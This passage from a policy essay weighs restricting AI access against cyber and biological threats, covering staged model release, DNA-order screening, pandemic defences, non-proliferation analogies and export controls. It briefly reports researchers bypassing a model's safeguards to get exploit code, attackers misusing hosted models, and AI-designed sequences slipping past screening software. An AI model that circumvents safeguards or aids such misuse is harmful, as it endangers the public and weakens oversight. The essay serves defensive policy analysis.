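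These defenders also got help late. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* that in October Anthropic enlisted 11 firms in a programme to bring Claude to people who protect industrial equipment. That was six months after Glasswing began and four weeks before the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Equipment that no longer gets updates won't be patched however long the delay, so its owners have to replace it or cut it off from networks that an attacker can reach.

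### Saxe's case against restriction

Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that restricting models hurts defenders more than attackers. He says defenders greatly outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. A skilled team of attackers can already break into almost any organisation by traditional means, so it gains less from a better model. Saxe thinks the outcome depends on which side adopts AI faster.

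Saxe also argues that attackers have good reason to avoid hosted models, because the provider logs what they do and can later expose their methods and targets. Restricting a hosted model therefore mainly keeps it from defenders. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he wrote that an attacker could run GLM-5.2 privately on eight server chips, without monitoring or refusals, while most defenders were barred from a more capable model. He proposes selling the best hosted models widely, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse.

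He also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models. He accepts that this would help attackers, but thinks it more dangerous for democracies to run their infrastructure on Chinese models. Someone could accept this argument about dependence on China and still disagree with him about Mythos Preview.

Some attackers do use hosted models. The hacker in Uren's example did, and the providers interfered little. Anthropic's *Security* page summarises a September report on eight months of operations in which attackers tried to use Claude. Monitoring evidently deters fewer people than Saxe's argument requires, and a wide release of Mythos Preview in April would have given some of these attackers access to it.

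Saxe thinks the risk of exposure was "costly enough to help limit attackers’ use" of AI agents until GLM-5.2 arrived. His account supports monitoring, which he favours, and is evidence that oversight of hosted models can hold back misuse until an open-weight model provides a way round it.

The best reply to Saxe is that early access gave defenders a lead when they most needed it. In April, Mozilla published hundreds of fixes, each a clue to a flaw that many users had not yet patched. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview turned some of these fixes into attacks within hours. Mozilla would have found the same flaws if everyone had got the model in April, but attackers would have had it too. Because few people outside the project had such a model, Mozilla could publish the fixes at much less risk than in October, when GLM-5.3 could exploit them for $1,000.

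That reply holds for defenders who had the model and could act on what it found. It barely applies to a hospital or a small software company outside the project, which had to wait for others to repair the products it uses. Companies made fast repairs with Opus 4.7, which suggests that more of them could have used a stronger model well. Wider access would probably have made less difference to volunteer projects, because their maintainers lacked time to deal with the reports they already had. Additional reports from new users of Mythos Preview might have slowed them further.

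Both arguments support the policy Anthropic gradually adopted, which was to start with a small group and then admit more defenders. The evidence suggests it could have admitted organisations able to fix their own code sooner. Much of what Saxe wants them to do, such as closing exposed administrator pages and requiring a second proof of identity at login, does not need a frontier model.

### Attacks so far

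If AI had already given attackers the advantage, one might expect a surge in attacks on newly found flaws. By November, VulnCheck had seen attackers exploit only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, including a critical one in Ghost, a program for publishing websites. Garrity takes the low number as evidence that the flaws were less dangerous than Anthropic suggested. Successful early repair could also explain it, since attackers gain little from a flaw that most users have patched.

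Saxe saw no crisis by July either. He read reports from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as showing that AI was mostly improving existing methods, such as reconnaissance and deceptive messages. But GLM-5.2 had been available for only two weeks at that point, and GLM-5.3 did not yet exist.

In one worrying case in August, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Such agents can run on either hosted or open-weight models, so the case does not show that open weights made the attack possible.

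It is also too early to count the attacks. In the break-ins that Farhang and Grossklags studied, victims took 198 days on average to discover the intruder. If that is still the average, companies that intruders broke into with GLM-5.3 on the day its weights were released will typically find out in mid-March 2027.

Even a complete count of attacks would not show how many the restriction prevented, because no one can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April 2026. A low count could mean that defenders used the delay well, but it could also mean that attackers were slow to adopt AI, as Saxe believes, or that they preferred using stolen passwords to exploiting new flaws. A high count would not prove that the restriction failed, because there might have been more attacks without it.

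Researchers could make a partial comparison, because Anthropic admitted some organisations in April and others in June or later. They could check whether the early group suffered fewer break-ins in the months between, but they would have to allow for Anthropic choosing the most important software first, which attracts more attackers and has more people to defend it. They would need to know when each partner found each flaw, fixed it and distributed the fix, and when attackers first used the flaw. Anthropic's ledger could supply some of those dates for open-source projects, but the partners would have to publish their own.

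## Biological threats, where defences take years to build

Within a month, Mozilla fixed most of the flaws that Mythos Preview found in Firefox, but protecting people from a new pathogen takes longer. After scientists design a vaccine, companies have to test it, make billions of doses and distribute them. Meanwhile the outbreak keeps spreading, even if whoever started it has been arrested. The COVID-19 vaccines reached people faster than any before them. Even so, low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from the American think tank IFP.

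Open-weight models usually match hosted ones within four to seven months, which is far too little time to build biological defences. If restricting models were the only way to delay a biological attack, defenders would have little chance of finishing in time. But an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and a downloaded model can help only with the skill. Suppliers can refuse to sell the materials and equipment, whichever model the attacker uses.

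Finding his laboratory would be harder. Michael O'Hanlon, replying to Chan in *AI risks from non-state actors*, points out that biological laboratories lack the "large, distinctive physical footprints" that make arms control easier. That is a reason to monitor what laboratories buy.

### Esvelt's plan

In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes three kinds of protection against pandemics. Delay keeps the knowledge and materials needed to cause a pandemic away from most people who might misuse them. Detection finds an outbreak while few people are infected, and defence stops everyone else from catching the disease. Esvelt does not expect delay to work forever, but it has to last "until reliable methods of containing pandemic viruses are available throughout the world".

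Biotechnology spreads much as AI does, only more slowly. Esvelt cites research finding that other laboratories needed about one year to repeat an advance made in a leading laboratory, undergraduates five, and high-school students 12 to 13. He estimated in 2022 that perhaps 30,000 people already had the skills to assemble a virus from published instructions. In his view, the main safeguard against disaster was that nobody had credibly identified a virus likely to cause a new pandemic. He therefore proposed a treaty, modelled on the nuclear test ban, against experiments that would identify one. He also wanted research institutions to insure against catastrophes that their work made possible.

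Governments can deter hostile states, but not people who want mass death for its own sake, whom Esvelt calls zealots. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would stop most lone zealots, though not a well-funded state programme. Esvelt estimates that universal screening would cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold.

Esvelt has used delay this way himself. In 2013 he thought of a gene drive based on the editing tool CRISPR, which could spread an altered gene through an entire wild species. He told nobody until he was confident that a second gene drive could overwrite the first. The first laboratory experiment confirmed that it could, and he writes that his team reported the result only because the reversal worked. AI developers can rarely delay until they are confident of a defence, because their rivals will reach the same ability within months.

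Since 2022, measures to delay misuse have advanced more than detection or defence. Esvelt wanted governments to require screening of DNA orders once free screening software was available, and later to require screening in machines that make DNA. The software now exists, and a new American policy covers both orders and machines, though only for some buyers. By contrast, IFP expects the response to an attack in the near future to look much like the response to COVID-19, with lockdowns and a long wait for vaccines. In August, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) were still working out in *Deterrence by Resilience* how the United States could build and pay for a continuous biological monitoring system.

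Even measures that only delay misuse have been slow to arrive. Toner thought the buffer for AI help with known pathogens had already begun by April 2025. The American policy takes full effect 30 months later, in October 2027, and largely makes an existing practice mandatory.

### How much AI helps novices

Whether 30 months is fast enough for defenders depends partly on how much AI helps people without training. The best evidence from a real laboratory comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025 to work through five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the best models from Anthropic,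 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. The researchers trained everyone in safety and in using AI models, but not in laboratory techniques, and everyone worked alone.

The trial's main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also got further on average, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

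Nine completions are too few to settle the matter. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered the novices slightly or more than doubled their chances. The researchers also had not planned this analysis before seeing the results.

The trial's participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. But an attacker might have a skilled partner, or more time than the trial's eight weeks. About one novice in 17 finished the core tasks under the trial's conditions, so lack of training is a serious obstacle but not an absolute one.

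AI helps novices much more with work they can do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on a range of biology benchmarks and found that access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On many benchmarks, novices with AI came close to human experts or beat them. AI made no clear difference on one benchmark, which asked for long answers about virology.

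Together, these results suggest that in 2025 the hard part of the work had shifted from knowing what to do to doing it. Models have improved since then. SecureBio, a non-profit that Esvelt co-founded, tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that it exceeded every human expert score on its tests of biological knowledge. The results were less conclusive for longer tasks that the model had to carry out itself. Neither kind of test involves a novice working in a laboratory, so nobody can infer from them how the 2025 trial would turn out today. Participants in that trial often failed because models gave them wrong details, which better models should do less often. No model can yet give a beginner the manual skill required, but a commercial laboratory can do the work for a customer who lacks it.

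### Who screens DNA orders

Anyone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence almost always has to buy synthetic DNA. A customer sends a sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. In screening, software compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and staff check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to order it. IFP and its partners examined more than 200 other points at which someone might intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as DNA orders. A DNA order shows who the customer is and what he wants to make, unlike an order for pipettes, which everyone in biology buys.

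Companies have voluntarily screened nucleic acid orders for about two decades. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace the practice to the first synthesis of a poliovirus in 2002, after which private groups developed screening software. In 2022, Esvelt estimated that members of the industry's screening consortium held 80% of the world market. *Competitive Compliance*, a February 2026 report from the American advocacy group ARI, cited expert estimates that 20% of orders still went unscreened. Both figures are rough, but they don't suggest that voluntary screening spread much between 2022 and 2026.

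The share of orders screened also overstates coverage. If a few large companies fill most orders, 80% of orders can be screened even though many small suppliers screen none, and an attacker needs only one such supplier. IFP counted about 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA and found their screening inadequate overall. In 2025, its authors had a short piece of a dangerous virus's genome delivered to a shared office without being asked any questions.

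The new American policy, NSTM-6, dates from 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its requirements. Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

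The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, who presumably include most potential attackers. A supplier that sells only to them does not have to screen. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, describes other weaknesses. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy applies only to new benchtop machines. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many machines already in laboratories. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly.

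Congress could extend the rules to every supplier. NTI wants it to merge two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the term that begins in January 2027. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American companies that make DNA in signing FAI's open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The DNA companies have a commercial reason to want a law, since those that now screen bear a cost that competitors that don't screen avoid.

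An American law alone would not reach enough suppliers. IFP's model of an attacker's choices suggests that raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing. In the model, the benefit grows quickly above 50 to 60%, and screening reduces the risk meaningfully at about 70 to 80%. About 25% of suppliers of gene-length DNA are in the United States, 33% in China and 11% in the European Union. If all three required screening and every supplier there complied, 69% would screen, or about 138 of the 200 suppliers. IFP's target for 2030 is more than 80%, so at least 23 suppliers elsewhere would also have to screen.

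Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects suppliers abroad to adopt American screening standards to keep their American customers, even without a law in their own countries. IFP spoke to at least one German company that had already switched to better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. The EU and New Zealand have proposed screening laws, and Britain has made mandatory screening a priority.

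IFP argues that screening DNA orders is still useful when one supplier is careless, provided attackers cannot tell which supplier it is. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracking stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that adopted LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves could not tell which ones. If 80% of DNA suppliers screened and their checks caught 90% of dangerous orders, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would fail 72% of the time on the first attempt, and the police might investigate. An attacker who knew which suppliers did not screen could avoid both risks. The American policy may make those suppliers easier to guess, since federally funded buyers have to know which suppliers the government has certified.

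### Whether screening needs constant renewal

Screening software traditionally looks for sequences that resemble known dangerous ones, but AI design tools can now produce proteins that work like a known protein and have quite different sequences. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues tested this weakness in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025). Thousands of AI-designed variants got past the software. The researchers then worked with its makers on an update, and the updated programs detected on average about 97% of the variants most likely to remain harmful. The researchers used computers to predict which variants would be harmful and did not make them.

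*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports a harder test, which followed within a year, of how four updated programs handled much shorter pieces of AI-designed sequences. Two reliably detected pieces of only 50 nucleotides without further changes, and the other two improved after another upgrade. This is a good result because 50 nucleotides is the shortest order that the American policy covers. Horvitz still says new approaches are urgently needed, because the design tools will keep improving.

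Sentinel Bio, which funds much of the work on screening, has similar doubts. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) say that technical advances in the preceding six months had already forced them to change their strategy. Researchers can now assemble genomes from shorter pieces of DNA, so screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough. AI agents may also defeat many current screening procedures unless those procedures are updated. Monrad and colleagues remain optimistic, but they accept that screening may become less robust than they had hoped, and they are prepared to give it lower priority if it does. Their doubts deserve some weight because a funder has little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of its own main project.

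Governments therefore have to keep screening up to date, but it is much easier to update than the safeguards on an open-weight model. When researchers find a weakness, the makers of the screening software can update it for every supplier that uses it, and the update works even against attackers who downloaded their AI tools years earlier. Benchtop synthesisers could remove this advantage. If a machine can make DNA without authorisation from a remote system, nobody can add a safeguard to it later, just as nobody can add one to a downloaded model. The American policy addresses new machines, but Monrad and colleagues know of nobody who works full-time on securing them.

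Developers of design tools could make screening easier by watermarking their tools' output. Google DeepMind has shown that it can put a hidden watermark into AI-designed proteins without spoiling their function, according to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. A supplier could use the mark to recognise designs from a trustworthy tool. A missing mark would be little reason for suspicion, because most legitimate sequences would not have one either.

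Screening can also fail because an attacker doesn't need to order synthetic DNA. Gronvall notes that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. Sentinel Bio is starting a second programme on other points of control, including live pathogens, contract research companies and automated laboratories. The last two matter more as AI improves, because they could supply the practical skill that most novices in the 2025 trial lacked.

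Renewing defences costs little compared with the possible harm. IFP cites an analysis in which mandatory screening in Britain would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net benefit of £150 million a year, which implies a cost of about £60 million a year. Checking customers has been the expensive part, but in one study AI assistance cut the cost per customer from $14.04 to $1.18 with no loss of accuracy.

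### Defences against any pathogen

Vaccines, like screening software, have to match a particular threat. Scientists can design one within a day of reading a virus's genome, and the United States and the G7 countries have set a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days. But Esvelt points out that the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus infected a quarter of the United States and perhaps half of Europe within 100 days of its first sequencing. A virus released in several airports at once would spread even faster. A capable attacker might also design it to resist existing vaccines, including the broad ones that cover whole virus families.

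Esvelt therefore puts more weight on measures that work against any pathogen. The costs in the table are his 2022 estimates, except the one for screening.

| Measure | Estimated cost | Work needed before it protects people | Depends on recognising the threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | About £60 million a year for the UK | Laws in the main supplier countries, then regular updates | Yes |
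| Genetic sequencing of wastewater at travel hubs | Under $1 billion a year for all 328 US ports of entry | A network of sampling sites and laboratories | No |
| Respirators for essential workers | Under $300 per person | A better design, then stockpiles and delivery plans | No |
| Germicidal light in buildings | $10,000–20,000 a year per 100 square metres | Safety studies, revised exposure limits, cheaper lamps | No |

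**Early detection.** Most disease monitoring looks for known pathogens, which an attacker can avoid using. Esvelt proposes sequencing all the genetic material in a sample and looking for any fragment that becomes exponentially more common, as the genes of every spreading pathogen must. If infections double every three days, a warning 30 days earlier comes when there are about a thousandth as many cases (2¹⁰ = 1,024). A basic worldwide network at busy airports might cost only tens of millions of dollars a year. How much a warning helps still depends on what people can do in response.

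**Protective equipment.** People could wear respirators to protect themselves in a pandemic. Esvelt counts about a tenth of the American population as essential to supplying food, water, power, policing and health care, and argues that a society can survive even a very lethal pandemic if those people can keep working safely. He budgets for a seventh of the population to leave a margin. At $300 each, equipping that many Americans would cost about $15 billion, or about $100 billion if he meant $300 for every resident. In 2022 nobody yet made a respirator that was cheap, comfortable and reliable enough for untrained people to wear all day, though he thought that designing one required no scientific breakthrough.

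Respirators can be ready before an attack, unlike a vaccine against an unknown virus. They also filter particles regardless of genetic sequence, so a better AI design tool gives an attacker little advantage against them. Stockpiles still need upkeep, and they help only if workers trust the equipment and receive it within days.

**Clean indoor air.** Ventilation and germicidal light protect people who take no precautions, even if they do not know that an outbreak has begun. Aircraft replace their cabin air more than 20 times an hour, and passengers were much less likely to catch COVID-19 there than in other indoor spaces, but ventilating ordinary buildings that much is expensive and often noisy. Esvelt prefers lamps that emit ultraviolet light at wavelengths too short to penetrate the outer layer of skin or the surface of the eye. These lamps kill airborne microbes in laboratory tests, but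 as of 2022 researchers had not shown how much they reduce infections among people, and there were too few safety studies to justify raising the exposure limits.

Employers might eventually pay for the lamps, because common infections cost the American economy about $2,000 per worker each year. At the 2022 price, lamps that prevented all of those losses would need five to ten workers per 100 square metres to break even. Lamps that prevented half would need ten to twenty, which is more crowded than most workplaces. Light-emitting diodes could be much cheaper, but their efficiency would first have to rise at least fiftyfold. Governments could help bring better lamps sooner by funding the safety studies now, since manufacturers have little reason to develop them until they know how brightly they may run them.

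## Whether access can be restricted permanently

Some of the biological defences that Esvelt proposes will take years to build, while open-weight models catch up within months. If those months are too few to build a defence, a government might try to keep a dangerous ability from ever spreading. In the invented power-grid example, a restriction that held the yearly hazard at 0.02 for ten years would limit the chance of a successful attack to 18%, compared with 32% for a one-year delay with a defence finished in time. A permanent restriction would therefore be very valuable if a government could maintain it without unacceptable drawbacks.

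### The case for non-proliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest case that governments can restrict access permanently. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They want to keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from terrorists and small hostile states, much as governments restrict fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons. Their plan has three parts.

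Under compute security, governments would know where every high-end AI chip is. Exporters would need licences, and officials would track inventories, alert allies to suspicious shipments and check that owners had scrapped their obsolete chips. Firmware, the software built into a chip, could report the chip's location. Under information security, developers would protect the weights of their most advanced models from hackers and from employees who might leak them. The third pillar, AI security, consists of safeguards and identity checks on hosted models. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to the screening of DNA orders.

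Each pillar blocks a different route to misuse. Without chips, an attacker can neither train nor run a model. If developers protect their weights, he cannot steal a model, and if their safeguards work, he cannot misuse one that they host. A company that publishes the weights of a dangerous model lets attackers bypass the last two pillars, so the plan works only if such companies stop publishing them.

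The best reason to think control could last is that so few companies can make advanced chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. The American Action Forum, a think tank, reports that the United States, Europe and Japan together account for 89% of the value added in chipmaking equipment. A few friendly governments could therefore control what every large AI developer needs. Rival powers also have a reason to co-operate, because a terrorist with a pathogen threatens China as much as the United States.

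### Limits on development

Governments could also try to stop dangerous abilities from arising by agreeing to limit how far anyone develops AI, because nobody can leak or copy a model that does not exist. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a proposal in AI Frontiers, would have the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. Its premise is that auditors can catch cheating without futuristic technology.

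Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, suggest a milder measure. Governments could notify each other before large training runs, as the United States and the Soviet Union did before dangerous naval manoeuvres under the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The United States and China, the two countries with the most to negotiate, controlled more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power when Klyman and Piliero wrote.

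Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to restrain each other even without a treaty. If one state's AI project threatened to give it lasting dominance, other states could sabotage the project, with anything from a covert cyberattack to a strike on its data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It is meant for contests between great powers and would do little to stop a criminal with a rented server.

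A limit on development would have to tighten over time. Suppose governments cap the computing that anyone may use to train a model, and a certain dangerous ability needs *N* times as much as the cap allows. If better algorithms halve the requirement every nine months, a developer could reach the ability without breaking the cap after

9 × log₂(*N*) months.

The delay is two and a half years if the ability needs ten times the compute the cap allows, and five years if it needs a hundred times. The real delay might be longer, because the cap would probably also slow algorithmic research by limiting how many large experiments developers could run, and followers would have no stronger model to distil.

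These delays are much longer than those staged access has produced. But a limit agreed in 2027 would be too late to restrict the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, which anyone can already get from Kimi K3.1 Pro. It would also deny defenders better models they could have used against attackers who have Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### What nuclear controls relied on

Nuclear non-proliferation is the main precedent for permanent restriction, and it has worked better than many people expected. Eighty years after the first bombs, only nine states and no terrorist groups have nuclear weapons. This has required decades of diplomacy, permanent inspections and sometimes force, including the American and Israeli strikes on Iranian facilities in June 2025.

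The nuclear non-proliferation regime relied partly on the fact that a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which very few states can produce. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the regime as an export cartel, in which suppliers sell material for power stations and refuse it to anyone who wants weapons. Such a cartel works only if those it refuses cannot get the material elsewhere.

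Klyman and Piliero add that inspectors can tell peaceful uses of nuclear technology from military ones. Under agreements with the United States, nearly 50 countries receive reactor fuel and promise not to enrich uranium, because power stations don't need bomb-grade material. Reactors and centrifuges are also hard to move unnoticed. AI has no such line between peaceful and military uses, since the same model can help one user design a drug and another design a nerve agent.

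How well the comparison holds depends on what a government is trying to control.

| What made control workable | Nuclear weapons | Training a frontier model | Running a published model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scarce input | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Up to hundreds of thousands of advanced chips | A few rented chips, later a gaming computer |
| Visible activity | Enrichment plants, reactors, missile tests | Very large data centres | Nothing distinctive |
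| Few parties to watch | A few dozen states | A few large companies | Anyone with a copy |
| Peaceful use easy to tell apart | Mostly | No | No |

Training a frontier model resembles a nuclear programme in several respects, but running a published model hardly does. Klyman and Piliero similarly think that governments can control who builds the most advanced models, but that stopping those models from spreading afterwards is nearly impossible.

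Toner uses a thought experiment to show how the nuclear regime would fail under the same conditions. In it, a bomb needs less uranium every year, and the uranium needs less enrichment. At first, inspectors can still track large quantities of uranium and the few plants able to enrich it. Eventually the traces of uranium in ordinary soil are enough, and anyone with a large plot of land comes under suspicion. The regime becomes "more and more invasive—and less and less effective".

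AI is progressing fast enough to make this a near-term concern. The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that 25 kilograms of uranium-235 could be enough for a bomb. If that amount halved every nine months, like the computing in the example above, it would fall below 3 grams in ten years.

### The June directive

The June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how a government can restrict a hosted model and how long the restriction might last. Chris McGuire said on ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a private letter that the company needed an export licence. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", so the order also covered foreigners living there, including those who worked for Anthropic.

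Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted defenders. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

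Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. It received the letter on 12 June and switched both models off for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including foreign ones.

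In return, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments will probably do more for oversight than the 18 days of controls.

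The controls kept little from attackers. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese developer's model that the order did not cover. Every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but the government's decision to lift the controls suggests that officials did not think the reported technique justified keeping them. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy in Focus, argues that the reversal showed how hard it is to sustain such a restriction while others offer comparable abilities.

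That is only part of the explanation, since the government also got the safeguards it wanted. But even if it had never lifted the ban, foreigners would have had a comparable hacking tool 145 days after the order, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The order may also have made foreign users less willing to rely on American models. Lawfare reports that Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model that any company anywhere could run on its own hardware. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen. These projects must have been under way before the order, but customers who fear a sudden cut-off still have a reason to choose open-weight models, which no provider can monitor.

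In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that sets out a transparent and fair process. But it complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the standard of recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if applied generally.

### Chips and remote access

A company can use an advanced chip without owning it by renting time on one in another country's data centre. This had long been a gap in American export controls. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, an analysis of a bill to close it, explains that since 2009 the Commerce Department had interpreted its powers as not covering cloud services. Renting had become one of the easiest ways to get round the controls by 2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*.

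The department closed much of the gap without waiting for Congress. In November its Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule that it said was meant to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). The rule controls the chips rather than the computing service. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered, or with a parent company, in China, another country under an American arms embargo, or Macau.

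According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and data centres that already provide remote access covered by it have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. To prevent smuggling, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

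"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores just under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Data centres that work together as a single system count as one.

A frontier developer may use hundreds of thousands of chips, so the limit is a serious obstacle to building the largest models this way. It is a much weaker obstacle to reproducing existing ones. With 16-bit arithmetic, a data centre at the limit can perform 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, it could repeat the main training of Kimi K2.5, about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, in

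5.8 × 10²⁴ / (0.4 × 7.5 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 1.9 × 10⁷ seconds,

or a little over seven months. If algorithms keep improving at the rate assumed above, the same data centre could train an equally capable model in two weeks by late 2029. Running a model takes far less. Saxe's estimate of eight server chips for GLM-5.2 comes to about 1% of the limit, and the rule doesn't apply at all to a criminal gang based in a country that it does not list.

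Chip controls also last only as long as governments want them. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption that the agency would refuse certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that selling China the H200, a later Nvidia chip, helps it build better frontier models. Ten months after this change, the same administration tightened a different control.

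Even a consistent policy would face smuggling and competition. AI Frontiers cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, and expects Chinese companies to eventually make comparable chips, since the controls give them more reason to try. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that people will get around any single point of control. It recommends several layers of control, including limits on training compute and on who can use finished models.

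### After the weights are public

Joe Khawam advised on export controls, among other things, during more than a decade as a lawyer at the US State Department. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), he argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Finding them requires asking what a person with a copy of the weights still needs.

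An attacker needs chips to run an open-weight model, and for the largest models most people have to rent them. A cloud company could check who its customers are and cut off those who attack others. This would hinder attackers using the newest open-weight models, as long as cloud companies in other countries did the same. But it would not hinder them for long, because models small enough to run on a gaming computer soon become as capable.

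A government can act more effectively before a model's weights are published, but no American rule in force in late 2026 was designed for that stage. In January 2025 the Biden administration added model weights to the export control list. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the control exempted open-weight models and covered only closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration never enforced it, and the November rule formally removed it.

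Courts might strike down a broader rule. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, and argues that any licensing system should include free speech protections in case they do.

American law would not reach most of the developers that matter, because they are Chinese. Hedlin (2026) complained in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the debate about AI safety had paid surprisingly little attention to open-weight models.

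China might restrict open-weight models for its own reasons. In July, Uren reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. That same month, Xi called for openness in AI, but also for "security and controllability". In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Webster takes this to mean that the government wants both and has not yet decided how to balance them.

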